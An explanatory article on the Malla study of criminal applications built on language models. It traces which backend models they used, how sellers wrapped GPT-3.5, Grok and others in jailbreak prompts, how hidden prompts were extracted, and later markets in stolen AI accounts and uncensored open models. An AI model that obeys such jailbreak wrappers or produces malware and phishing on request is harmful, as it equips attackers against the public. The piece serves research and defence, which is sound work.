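# The Malla study by XiaoFeng Wang and colleagues: which AI models criminal services ran on, and what providers were asked to do

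## What the study examined and how it traced the models

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to write text, including computer code. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse requests for malware or phishing emails. Since early 2023, people have used language models to build applications that are advertised as answering such requests. Some sell these applications on criminal forums, but many more put them on ordinary websites for anyone to use. *Malla*, by Zilong Lin, Jian Cui, Xiaojing Liao and XiaoFeng Wang (2024), is the first systematic study of these applications. The researchers collected 212 of them, which they call Mallas, short for "malicious LLM applications". A buyer can't tell much from a name like BadGPT or EscapeGPT about which language model writes the answers, and the researchers spend much of the paper trying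 to find out.

The four authors, all then at Indiana University Bloomington, posted a preprint in January 2024. Lin and colleagues presented the final version that August at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security. Lin, the first author, was a doctoral student whom Liao and Wang advised together, and Wang is listed last. The paper credits none of the findings to Wang alone. Slashdot's *The Underground World of Black-Market AI Chatbots is Thriving* (2024) includes two remarks that Wang made to the magazine Fast Company that September. One explains why the group took up the subject so early: "we don't want to wait until the big harm has already been done." The other is that the researchers hoped to get ahead of the attackers. Neither remark is about particular models or what their providers should do.

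Most of these applications have no model of their own. The maker opens an account with a provider and sends each user's question through an API, a paid connection that lets outside software use a model running on the provider's computers. The model that produces the answers is called the backend model, whatever name the application carries. If the provider has trained it to refuse certain requests, the maker can add a jailbreak prompt, which is text that gets the model to answer them anyway, or look for a backend that does not refuse them.

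### Fourteen services and 198 projects

Wang and colleagues sorted Mallas into two kinds. A Malla service is sold on an underground market or forum, while a Malla project is open to anyone on Poe, a chatbot site owned by Quora, or on FlowGPT, a similar site. Users of both sites build and share applications that run on models the sites supply.

To find services, Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords and gathered 13,353 listings from November 30, 2022 to October 12, 2023. Only 25 of these advertised a Malla, and they covered 14 distinct services. With approval from their university's ethics board, the researchers then tried to obtain working copies, asking for a free sample first and paying only when the seller gave none. They obtained nine services, two as free samples and seven by purchase. The DarkBERT seller became suspicious when asked about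 the product and canceled the sale. The researchers paid in Bitcoin for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing. They also never obtained DarkBARD, which forum users had called a scam.

To find projects, the researchers used GPT-4 to extract topic words from the listings for criminal services, then made 73 search terms out of them. Searching Poe and FlowGPT with these terms returned 749 applications. A text classifier for not-safe-for-work content flagged 571 of them as suspicious. This is a rough filter, because lewd or offensive text is a poor indicator of criminal intent. The researchers then sent malicious prompts to each flagged application, three times per prompt. If at least one of the three answers was usable (code that compiled, a readable phishing email, or a fake web page that a browser could display), they counted the application as a Malla project. They found 125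 such projects on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Of these, 184 could produce malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails, and 31 could create phishing pages.

One success in three tries is a low threshold, and interpreting it requires knowing how often a plain model would meet it. Lin and colleagues report no such control. The closest substitute in their data is BadGPT, a service they class as running on a "censored" model, GPT-3.5, with no jailbreak. When they asked it for malicious code, 22% of its answers compiled, compared with averages of 26% and 30% for the projects on Poe and FlowGPT. If the three tries were independent, a model with BadGPT's rate would have about a 53% chance of passing on a single prompt (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53), and each further prompt would raise that chance. An ordinary chatbot on GPT-3.5 might well have qualified. Lin and colleagues could have used GPT-3.5 as a control,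 because they had collected its answers to the same kind of prompt for another purpose, but the paper does not score those answers for usability.

The instructions that the projects' makers wrote are better evidence that people built these projects for misuse. The researchers could read the prompts of 143 projects directly. Another 55 projects hid their prompts, so the researchers tried to get each application to repeat its own instructions, which worked on 54 of them. To check the method, they also tried it on the projects with visible prompts, where it worked on 93%. They count all of these prompts as jailbreaks, and the most frequent terms in them include "illegal", "unethical", "hacker" and "evil".

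### Finding the backend

The projects' models were easy to trace because Poe and FlowGPT name the backend model on each application's page, so the researchers only had to read 198 pages. They identified the model behind XXXGPT, one of the services, in the same way, from a demonstration copy on Poe.

The other services took more work to trace. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, in which Lin and colleagues found calls to Davinci-003 and Davinci-002, two older OpenAI models. BadGPT ran on a website, so the researchers monitored the traffic between their own computer and the site. The headers, contents and responses pointed to GPT-3.5. For DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, traffic and web pages suggested which models were in use, but the researchers' conference slides label these findings "only evidence", and they wanted to confirm them by a second method.

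The second method was a classifier that predicts which model wrote a given answer. Lin and colleagues list six candidate models in the paper's artifact appendix: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and the two Davinci models) and three downloadable ones (Pygmalion-13B, GPT-J and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored). They gave each model 20 malicious coding prompts at 21 settings of "temperature" (how much randomness goes into the output), six times at each setting. Six of the 15,120 queries failed, leaving 15,114 answers to train on. The researchers used two existing tools, one for prose and one for code, to turn every answer into a list of numbers, then trained a neural network to identify the model from those numbers. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the answers and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. Precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that the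 network was right 87% of the time when it attributed an answer to a model, and that it correctly identified 87% of the answers a model had actually written. The classifier attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored.

The classifier can only choose among the six models it was trained to recognize, so it labels an answer from any other model as whichever of the six it most resembles. The 0.87 doesn't reflect this kind of error, because every answer in the test came from one of the six. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models were not on the list, though the researchers knew of projects that used them. The list also predates later tools, such as one built on xAI's Grok that a seller posted in February 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The risk of a wrong label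 is small for the three services in question, since the classifier's results match the sellers' own descriptions and the network traffic. It would be much larger if someone used the classifier alone on an unknown service.

### The tally

The paper identifies eight backend models, for seven services and all 198 projects.

| Backend model | Developer | Weights | "Uncensored" in the paper | Projects | Services |
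|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | closed | no | 174 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | closed | no | 6 | 0 |
| Davinci-003 | OpenAI | closed | yes | 0 | 2 |
| Davinci-002 | OpenAI | closed | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Claude-instant | Anthropic | closed | no | 14 | 0 |
| Claude-2-100k | Anthropic | closed | no | 2 | 0 |
| Pygmalion-13B | PygmalionAI | open | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Tap | open | yes | 0 | 1 |

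Lin and colleagues give no combined shares, so the percentages here are calculated from their counts. Of the 205 Mallas with an identified backend, 186 (91%) ran on OpenAI's models, 16 (8%) on Anthropic's and three (1.5%) on models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's further consent. The other two services they obtained, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts. Lin and colleagues assign these no backend in the paper, but the conference slides list both under GPT-3.5. Including them would bring OpenAI's count to 188 of 207, still 91%.

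These shares describe the sample well but criminal use of language models in general much less well. Of the 205 traced Mallas, 198 come from Poe and FlowGPT, where builders choose a backend from the site's menu, so a model on neither menu could not appear among those 198. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 also led because it lacked the query limits of the alternatives, which again has more to do with access than with suitability for crime. The makers of the other seven traced services did not depend on those menus in the same way, and six of the seven services still ran on OpenAI models. This gives some support to the overall picture, though seven cases is a small number.

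The sample leaves out people who run a model on their own machine, because they need no seller or hosting page and a search of listings and hosting pages will not find them. Such use has since become cheap. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes models with their refusals removed that run on a laptop costing about $400. The sample therefore underrepresents open-weight models, and the size of this bias can't be determined from these data.

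The undelivered services leave another gap. The slides list WormGPT as claiming to use an uncensored model, but the researchers could not check this, and they had no information on FraudGPT's backend. WormGPT is therefore missing from the tally, although it is the only service whose income they could estimate. Based on payments to two cryptocurrency addresses, they put it at $28,325 between July and September 2023. Other buyers also reported paying WormGPT and getting no access, so part of that money may have bought nothing. Lin and colleagues warn that relying on what they could find and fingerprint may have biased the study.

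Of the 212 Mallas in the study, 14 were on sale in underground venues and the other 198 were on two public websites. Only five of the nine underground venues were markets on Tor, the anonymity network that "dark web" usually refers to. Press accounts have made the sample sound more sinister. Slashdot describes more than 200 malicious models "listed on underground marketplaces", and OODA Loop's *Welcome to the Era of BadGPTs*, which carries text from the Wall Street Journal, describes over 200 hacking services "being sold and populated on the dark web". The paper's abstract makes this mistake easy because it mentions all 212 Mallas and "underground marketplaces" together. The difference matters for any remedy because a provider or platform can look up an application on Poe far more easily than it can trace an anonymous seller.

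### Two meanings of "uncensored"

Wang and colleagues divide backends into censored and uncensored, and the second term has caused confusion. In the introduction and results, they define an uncensored model by its behavior, as one that will generate any content, however harmful, without intentional filtering. In the background section, though, they introduce the term while discussing open-source models that developers can run independently of a vendor's API and so without the vendor's restrictions. Read on its own, that passage implies that whether a model is uncensored depends on who holds the weights.

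Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored qualify under both definitions. Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 qualify only under the first, because nobody outside OpenAI could download them, and the researchers found no copies in public repositories. They still classed both models as uncensored, so they were clearly using the definition based on behavior. To support this classification, they report that WolfGPT and Evil-GPT sent requests to these models with no jailbreak prompt in the code, and that DarkGPT's seller advertised the absence of censorship.

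Readers have interpreted "uncensored model" differently. Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, took it to mean an open-source model with minimal safety checks. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* took it to mean a model that had not been fine-tuned to human preferences or that lacked filters on input and output, which could include a closed model. The Malla paper's table of services marks five of the nine obtained services as built on an uncensored model. One of the five, EscapeGPT, turned out to run on GPT-3.5, apparently with a jailbreak; the slides label the same column "claimed infrastructure", so the entry reflects the seller's claim. Three others ran on the Davinci models. A reader who equates "uncensored" with "open source" will conclude that more than half of the obtained services depended on downloadable models, but the study found only one that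 did, FreedomGPT.

Wang and colleagues recommend that vendors ship models with strong safeguards by default and grant access to uncensored ones mainly to vetted users. A company that serves a model through its own API can make these changes at any time. OpenAI withdrew both Davinci models on January 4, 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. PygmalionAI has no comparable way to withdraw the copies of Pygmalion-13B that people have already downloaded.

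## Services built on OpenAI and Anthropic models

All eight services built on commercial models used OpenAI's. XXXGPT, EscapeGPT, BadGPT and, according to the slides, CodeGPT and MakerGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse criminal requests. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT ran on the older Davinci models, which seldom refused. The study found only free projects using Anthropic's Claude models. Lin and colleagues don't break down the projects' results by model, so their data can't show whether Claude was harder to misuse or just chosen less often.

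### Jailbreaks for sale

A jailbreak prompt often tells the model to play a character who follows no rules. The application's maker writes the prompt, and the application puts it before whatever the user types. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were only such prompts, and each cost 10 "bytes", the token of the site Hack Forums. BadGPT's seller charged $120 a month for GPT-3.5, apparently without a jailbreak prompt.

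EscapeGPT's underlying model is the hardest to identify. The paper's table labels the service "uncensored", but its web traffic listed GPT-3.5 along with a jailbreak setting. The researchers also got the application to reveal part of its instructions, which included a villainous character much like one in a jailbreak that was already public. However, a 2025 paper by the same team repeats a report that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J, an older model with open weights. The classifier identified the model as GPT-3.5 when GPT-J was also an option, so the evidence favors GPT-3.5, though a label in web traffic doesn't prove which model runs on the server.

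Lin and colleagues say GPT-3.5 was popular partly because it lacked query limits and partly because far more jailbreak prompts were circulating for it than for GPT-4. They also call GPT-3.5 "particularly susceptible" to jailbreaks. The number of applications built on a model is weak evidence of susceptibility, since people write the most jailbreaks for the model that most people use.

The researchers also tested whether free jailbreak prompts could produce code similar to what the paid services generated. They tried 744 public jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, each with a request for malicious code, and kept the 96 that still worked. Combining these with their own set of malicious prompts produced 3,908 answers containing code. They compared this code with the services' code using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of elements two samples share by the number of distinct elements across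 both. Identical samples score 1, and samples with nothing in common score 0. For MakerGPT and XXXGPT, the closest match scored 0.84, and in one pair the code was identical except for the comments.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the sold code can be "highly similar" to the free code, but only the closest matches are. Each service's code had an average similarity of 0.20 to 0.26 with the free code, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 with the other services' code. The maximum scores are high partly because the free collection is so large. The best match among thousands of samples will tend to score higher than the best match among the services' 146. Evil-GPT shows the same small difference in averages even though it used no jailbreak, so the difference can't indicate borrowed prompts. The 96 free jailbreaks that still worked are stronger evidence that buyers were overpaying.

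### How much safety training got in the way

To measure quality, the researchers sent every service 31 malicious prompts, three times each. Twenty-one asked for code in Python or C/C++, five for phishing emails and five for phishing pages. A program checked whether each answer to a coding prompt contained a block of code (the paper calls this format compliance) and whether the code compiled. The table gives the share of all answers to the coding prompts that passed each check.

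| Service | Backend model | Jailbreak | Answers containing code | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | apparently | 78% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | GPT-3.5 | yes | 52% | 29% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | none reported | 35% | 22% |
| MakerGPT | GPT-3.5 | yes | 24% | 11% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | yes | 14% | 5% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | none reported | 100% | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | no | 100% | 57% |
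| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | none reported | 90% | 21% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | no | 89% | 52% |

The average share of answers containing code was about 0.41 for the five GPT-3.5 services ((0.35 + 0.52 + 0.78 + 0.24 + 0.14) ÷ 5) and about 0.95 for the four services on models that the paper calls uncensored ((1.00 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.89) ÷ 4). The paper doesn't give averages by type of model, so these are calculated from the table.

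The difference is smaller for code that compiled, at 27% for the GPT-3.5 services and 49% for the others. Among answers that contained any code, the GPT-3.5 services did better, with about 66% compiling against 51% for the others. One would expect this if safety training made GPT-3.5 answer less often without making its answers worse.

Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the answers without code were refusals, but they do report refusals for the projects on Poe and FlowGPT. Nearly all of these projects combined a safety-trained model with a jailbreak, yet when asked for a phishing page, those on Poe still declined on ethical grounds 55% of the time and those on FlowGPT 48% of the time.

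A determined user can quickly ask again after a refusal, though. If every try were independent, someone using a GPT-3.5 service would need about two and a half tries on average to get any code (1 ÷ 0.41), compared with about one on an uncensored model. The real number is probably higher, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, but refusals still only slow such users down.

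Comparing nine services can't prove that safety training caused the gap, because the services differ in much more than safety training. Their models differ in age and design, and every seller added different instructions. XXXGPT, with a jailbreak, produced code less than half as often as BadGPT, which apparently had none, so a seller's instructions could make a service worse. OpenAI may also have learned to block some of these prompts by the tests in September and October 2023, because CodeGPT and MakerGPT had been on sale since April. Chance is a smaller concern, because all four uncensored services scored above all five GPT-3.5 services. If the labels were random, this would happen only once in 126 times, the number of ways to pick four services out of nine. A proper test would send the same requests to one model with and without its safety training.

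This comparison also depends on whether EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J or GPT-3.5, which is uncertain. EscapeGPT had the highest share of compilable code in the table (42 of 63 answers, against 41 for DarkGPT) and produced a working phishing page in all 15 tries. If it ran on GPT-3.5, a good jailbreak overcame most of the obstacles created by safety training, and the low GPT-3.5 average mainly reflects the other sellers' poor jailbreaks. If it ran on GPT-J, that average falls to 31% and the gap widens.

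Code that compiled often failed as an attack. The researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-center system, and ran the 22 that compiled against a copy of it. None worked, and most only printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. On WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable program for practicing attacks, seven of 39 exploits succeeded. All seven came from XXXGPT and BadGPT, two GPT-3.5 services with poor scores in the table. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognized 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. These results come from 2023 models and are weak evidence of what a jailbroken model could do now. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had a working exploit for a previously unknown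 flaw. Google's analysts believe an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw.

### The end of the Davinci models

By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked: CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT. BadGPT and EscapeGPT were unavailable because their websites had shut down. The other three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models that January. All but one of the 25 advertising listings stayed up.

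OpenAI turned off a model on its own computers, and every application that depended on the model stopped working the same day. OpenAI did not have to identify the sellers or know that they existed. Lin and colleagues call this a deprecation, the software industry's word for phasing out an old product, and don't suggest that crime was the reason. The sellers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT could have edited their code to call another OpenAI model, but the newer ones would have refused many of the requests. The researchers saw none of the three services return by March.

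This shows how much power a provider has over a model it hosts, but OpenAI's action cut off every customer of the Davinci models, including those who used them lawfully. OpenAI could hardly have done the same with GPT-3.5, then one of its main products, to stop a few criminal services. The three services that jailbroke GPT-3.5 and did not depend on their own websites were all still running after the winter. The researchers had reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the paper mentions no reply from any of them.

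### What the researchers asked of providers

For models that stay in use, Lin and colleagues recommend that providers use the 182 jailbreak prompts and 45 malicious requests the researchers collected and published. Providers could add these to their moderation filters, the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They could also retrain the models on these prompts, paired with the answers a model should give, using human ratings to reinforce the right behavior. Because sellers keep writing new jailbreaks, the researchers also recommend a monitoring system that finds them and continuously updates the filters and the training.

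The paper does not test any of these measures. The closest it comes is a trial of public jailbreaks, in which 648 of 744 failed on GPT-3.5. Some of the 648 may never have worked, but the result is consistent with OpenAI blocking jailbreaks as they became known. Such blocking has limits, since a seller needs only one working jailbreak and 96 still worked.

Google has since followed much of this advice. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, describes a person who got the Gemini model's help with phishing and break-ins over several weeks by pretending to be in a hacking competition. Google disabled the person's accounts and used what it had seen to strengthen its classifiers and the model. The case shows that a provider can carry out the recommendations, but not how well they work, because Google gives no figures on how often the improved model refuses such requests.

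### Later tools and the market in stolen access

Sellers were still using the same method on newer models two years later. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two tools that sellers had advertised on BreachForums under the name WormGPT. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* dates the posts to October 26, 2024 and February 25, 2025, and reports that customers used both tools through Telegram chatbots. The older tool ran on Mistral AI's Mixtral and the newer one on xAI's Grok. According to The Record, Cato's researchers found that the newer tool was a wrapper that gave Grok hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards. XXXGPT's seller had done much the same with GPT-3.5.

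Vitaly Simonovich of Cato told The Record that xAI could in theory recognize these instructions and revoke the senders' API keys, but that this could turn into "a cat-and-mouse game". An API key is the password that identifies a paying customer's software, and a seller who loses one can open another account. xAI did not answer The Record's requests for comment, so it isn't known whether the company tried this.

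The seller of Xanthorox, a more elaborate service, advertised it as a private AI system built for malware and phishing. Google's analysts found that it actually combined open-source hacking tools with public models such as Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Like most Mallas, it had no model of its own. Google disabled the accounts linked to the abuse, Security Affairs reports in *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI*, but a product that uses several models can keep running after it loses access to one.

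Bans are also becoming less effective because accounts are now cheap and easy to replace. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes software that automatically registers premium accounts, bypasses the checks meant to stop this, and immediately cancels the subscriptions. Other programs pool many Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection, so a provider monitoring one account for suspicious use sees only a fraction of a person's requests. The groups that Google found using these tools have links to China and mostly spy rather than sell, but much of the software is public. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces that pooling services leave. This would extend monitoring to accounts, whereas Lin and colleagues proposed monitoring prompts.

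Others buy stolen access. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, described the market to the Financial Times in September 2026, and IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) summarized the interview. Dark-web sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Because the companies look for abuse and close accounts, some sellers guarantee a free replacement for a banned account. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found smaller discounts, of 70% to 90%, and traced the supply to fake sign-ups and hijacked accounts.

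*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes victims facing fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day, and a few reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. It also describes Jet Night, a service with an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, which Google believes runs on stolen keys. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) lists banks, retailers, technology companies and transport companies among the sectors affected. Enforcement is harder for providers because the key they must revoke belongs to a legitimate business, and the criminal can move on to another customer's key.

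### Do filters and bans work?

The companies' own misuse reports can't settle this. OpenAI reported a week before Cato published its findings that governments including Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using ChatGPT to write malware and mass-produce disinformation, as The Record noted. Anthropic found people in more than 20 countries trying to use Claude for malicious purposes, according to an account of its latest quarterly report in 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a September 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Such reports show that the companies find a good deal of abuse, but not how much they miss, and a longer list of bans could mean either better detection or more crime.

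Skeptics reply to the study's recommendations that filters and bans make misuse harder but don't end it. Evidence since 2024 supports them that misuse continues, since sellers have kept finding jailbreaks and replacing accounts. Whether the added difficulty matters depends on who faces it. A state's hackers can automate their way around a ban, but many people on criminal forums are far less capable. Sophos, in *AI in the underground*, found forum users asking each other for help with basic setup and access. Lin and colleagues worried most about people with few technical skills, whom a refusal or a closed account is most likely to discourage.

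It is hard to tell from underground prices whether bans are working. According to SecurityBrief US, Google found in September 2026 that average underground prices for AI logins had more than doubled during the year. Bans could have caused this by making working accounts scarcer, but Google also saw a sharp rise in demand, which would also raise prices. Even at double the price, a stolen login can cost much less than a legitimate subscription. Hultquist complains that attackers now get their AI cheaply while the companies defending themselves pay full price.

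Of the measures Lin and colleagues proposed, retraining works best against this market. Sellers will replace a banned account, but safety training is part of the model and applies to whoever is logged in, so someone who buys a stolen Claude login still has to get past Claude's refusals. This advantage lasts only as long as the provider keeps control of the model, which Mistral gave up when it published Mixtral's weights.

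## Downloadable uncensored models and the dispute over open weights

Only three of the traced Mallas ran on weights that anyone can download. FreedomGPT, which charged $10 for 100 messages, used Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. Its maker called the model "Liberty", but Lin and colleagues found that the project's public code linked to a download of Luna AI. The service kept running after OpenAI retired the Davinci models. The other two, both free projects on FlowGPT, used Pygmalion-13B, a version of Meta's Llama adapted for role-play.

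However, its customers got weaker results than Davinci users did. The researchers tested both open models the same way they had tested the services. The table compares the results with those of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, which used the Davinci models.

| Model | Weights | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Readable emails that also passed a spam filter | Phishing pages that displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
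| Davinci-003 (Evil-GPT) | closed | 57% | 93% | 27% | 20% |
| Davinci-002 (WolfGPT) | closed | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| Pygmalion-13B | open | 47% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | open | 17% | 87% | 13% | 0% |

Pygmalion-13B came close to the Davinci models on code. Its gap to Davinci-002 was about three answers out of 63. Luna AI was far behind. It always produced code, but five times out of six the code didn't compile.

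Open and closed models have both improved greatly since then, so a criminal choosing between them today would care about the current gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

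The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

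### Counting the uncensored models

Three of the Malla researchers later tried to find out how many uncensored models people could download. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. It held over 700,000 language models by June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install, so they couldn't test them all. They built a graph that linked each model to the models and datasets it came from, then used a neural network to classify each model from its own description and those of its neighbors. They had trained the network on 1,218 models described as uncensored and 1,218 whose makers said they had trained them for safety. It labeled 11,598 of the 17,104 models in the graph as uncensored.

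About 92% of the models in the graph turned up in searches for terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd", so the researchers were mostly sorting models that already looked likely to be uncensored. The finding therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of all open models are uncensored.

To check the labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the models labeled uncensored and judged all 84 to be uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for the censored models they tested.

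The researchers drew only 48 of the 84 models at random, 12 from each of four categories. They then added the models from which those 48 derived. Compressed models make up about three quarters of the full set, but only 12 of the random draws came from that category. If the network had mislabeled 22% of that category, a random sample of 12 would still contain no errors about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

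Compressed models also inflate the headline number, because people often upload several versions of the same model. A compressed model is usually an existing model stored with less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Without the 8,647 compressed models, 2,951 remain. The compressed versions matter for access because they are the ones that fit on a home computer, but they add few new capabilities.

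The count also includes general-purpose models that nobody built for misuse. Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral published without moderation mechanisms, has the most downloads, at almost 20 million. The ten most downloaded models account for about 47% of all downloads in the study, based on its average of 15,461 per model. Most of these ten are general-purpose models, such as Mistral's and the older GPT-Neo series. The download figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for uncensored models and an even poorer measure of crime.

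The applications people built with the models give a better idea of their use. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on models from their list. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Sexual role-play's large share is partly a result of the search, because two of the seven directories they used list only sexual chatbots. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, they found another 229 applications. They classed 14 of these as malicious, of which 11 were for role-play and three were for storytelling that the paper calls "not safe for work". One of the 14, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler and answered nearly all of the researchers' prompts about Hitler and racist hate. The paper counts sexual role-play as cybercrime, although it is legal between adults in many countries. But Muah.AI, a role-play application with over 14,000 active users,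 has reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse.

Of 16,106 listings on three criminal forums, only 32 mentioned models on the researchers' list. About 20 of these advertised applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to run a free substitute for services like WormGPT at home.

A separate study suggests that there really are thousands of modified models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covers 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, though it also relied on a keyword search. The researchers tested 20 representative modified models and found that they complied with unsafe requests much more often than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2% of them.

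### Vetted access

Lin and colleagues asked vendors to reserve uncensored models mainly for vetted users and research projects, but did not ask for a complete ban. Security testers have lawful reasons to ask a model for attack code. A company that serves its model through an API can check who a customer is, record the requests and close the account if the customer lied.

Z.ai tried something like this in August 2026. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks.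 It planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to partners and verified users at first.

Z.ai then published the weights. Abliteration.ai now sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without its safety guardrails, through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company's co-founder says that defenders need such models to imitate attackers quickly. Z.ai had much the same reason for its partner program, but it no longer chooses who qualifies. Abliteration.ai could vet its customers because it runs the model for them, but nobody can vet people who download the weights and run them at home.

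By 2025, Lin and colleagues were directing their requests to other companies. They asked services that rent out computing power or training tools, such as Amazon's cloud and Hugging Face's AutoTrain, to vet the data that customers train on. They asked model repositories to look for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for users to report them. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models on their list, and flagging a model doesn't take it down. They also wanted lawmakers to set comprehensive rules on developing, deploying and distributing high-risk models, but did not say what uploaders should have to do.

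The researchers sent their findings to Hugging Face and five other repositories. They report replies from two, OpenCSG and WiseModel, which thanked them and promised to use the list to improve their services. OpenCSG hosted 2,473 of the models and WiseModel hosted one. The researchers don't say whether either site removed anything.

Repositories could still make uncensored models harder to find, which would matter most to people with little skill. But the request to vet for "uncensored" models is too broad. A site that followed the 2025 list would have to act against Mistral-7B-v0.1, which many developers use for ordinary work. A narrower rule could target models advertised for attacks. The study found that 413 of the 11,598 models had descriptions mentioning offensive cybersecurity, though some of those probably serve professional testers.

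### What a developer gives up with the weights

People who want to restrict open weights argue first that nobody can recall them once released, and the evidence for this is good. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face also had copies on at least one of five other repositories. Taking down the original would not remove those copies or any on private computers.

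Michigan Public points out that developers also can't see what people ask a model that runs on someone else's machine. This makes misuse hard to stop or measure. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, such as a pro-ISIS chat room user's claim to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The problem is smaller when a criminal sells access to an open model, because investigators can buy the service and test it.

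Sophos tested Luciferus, a service that a seller advertised on the Exploit forum on August 24, 2026, as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the forum price ran from $35 to $75 a month. When Sophos's researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer, it supplied source code and an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it works.

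Luciferus also illustrates the argument that developers can't patch weights after releasing them. When a provider blocks a jailbreak, every service that relies on that jailbreak has to find another. A seller who runs an open model can keep using the same version, and Sophos thinks this makes Luciferus more stable than a jailbroken service. Luciferus's seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is really a model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

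Other recent cases involve both open and closed models. Cato Networks found that Nytheon AI, a dark-web service, used several legitimate open models, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. Its operator still wrote long instructions telling it to ignore content policies, much as the makers of Mallas did with GPT-3.5. Kriminal.ai advertised "no filters, no guardrails", but researchers at ThreatDown traced it to xAI's closed model Grok, as SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports. An advertisement for an unrestricted model is therefore poor evidence that a criminal is using open weights.

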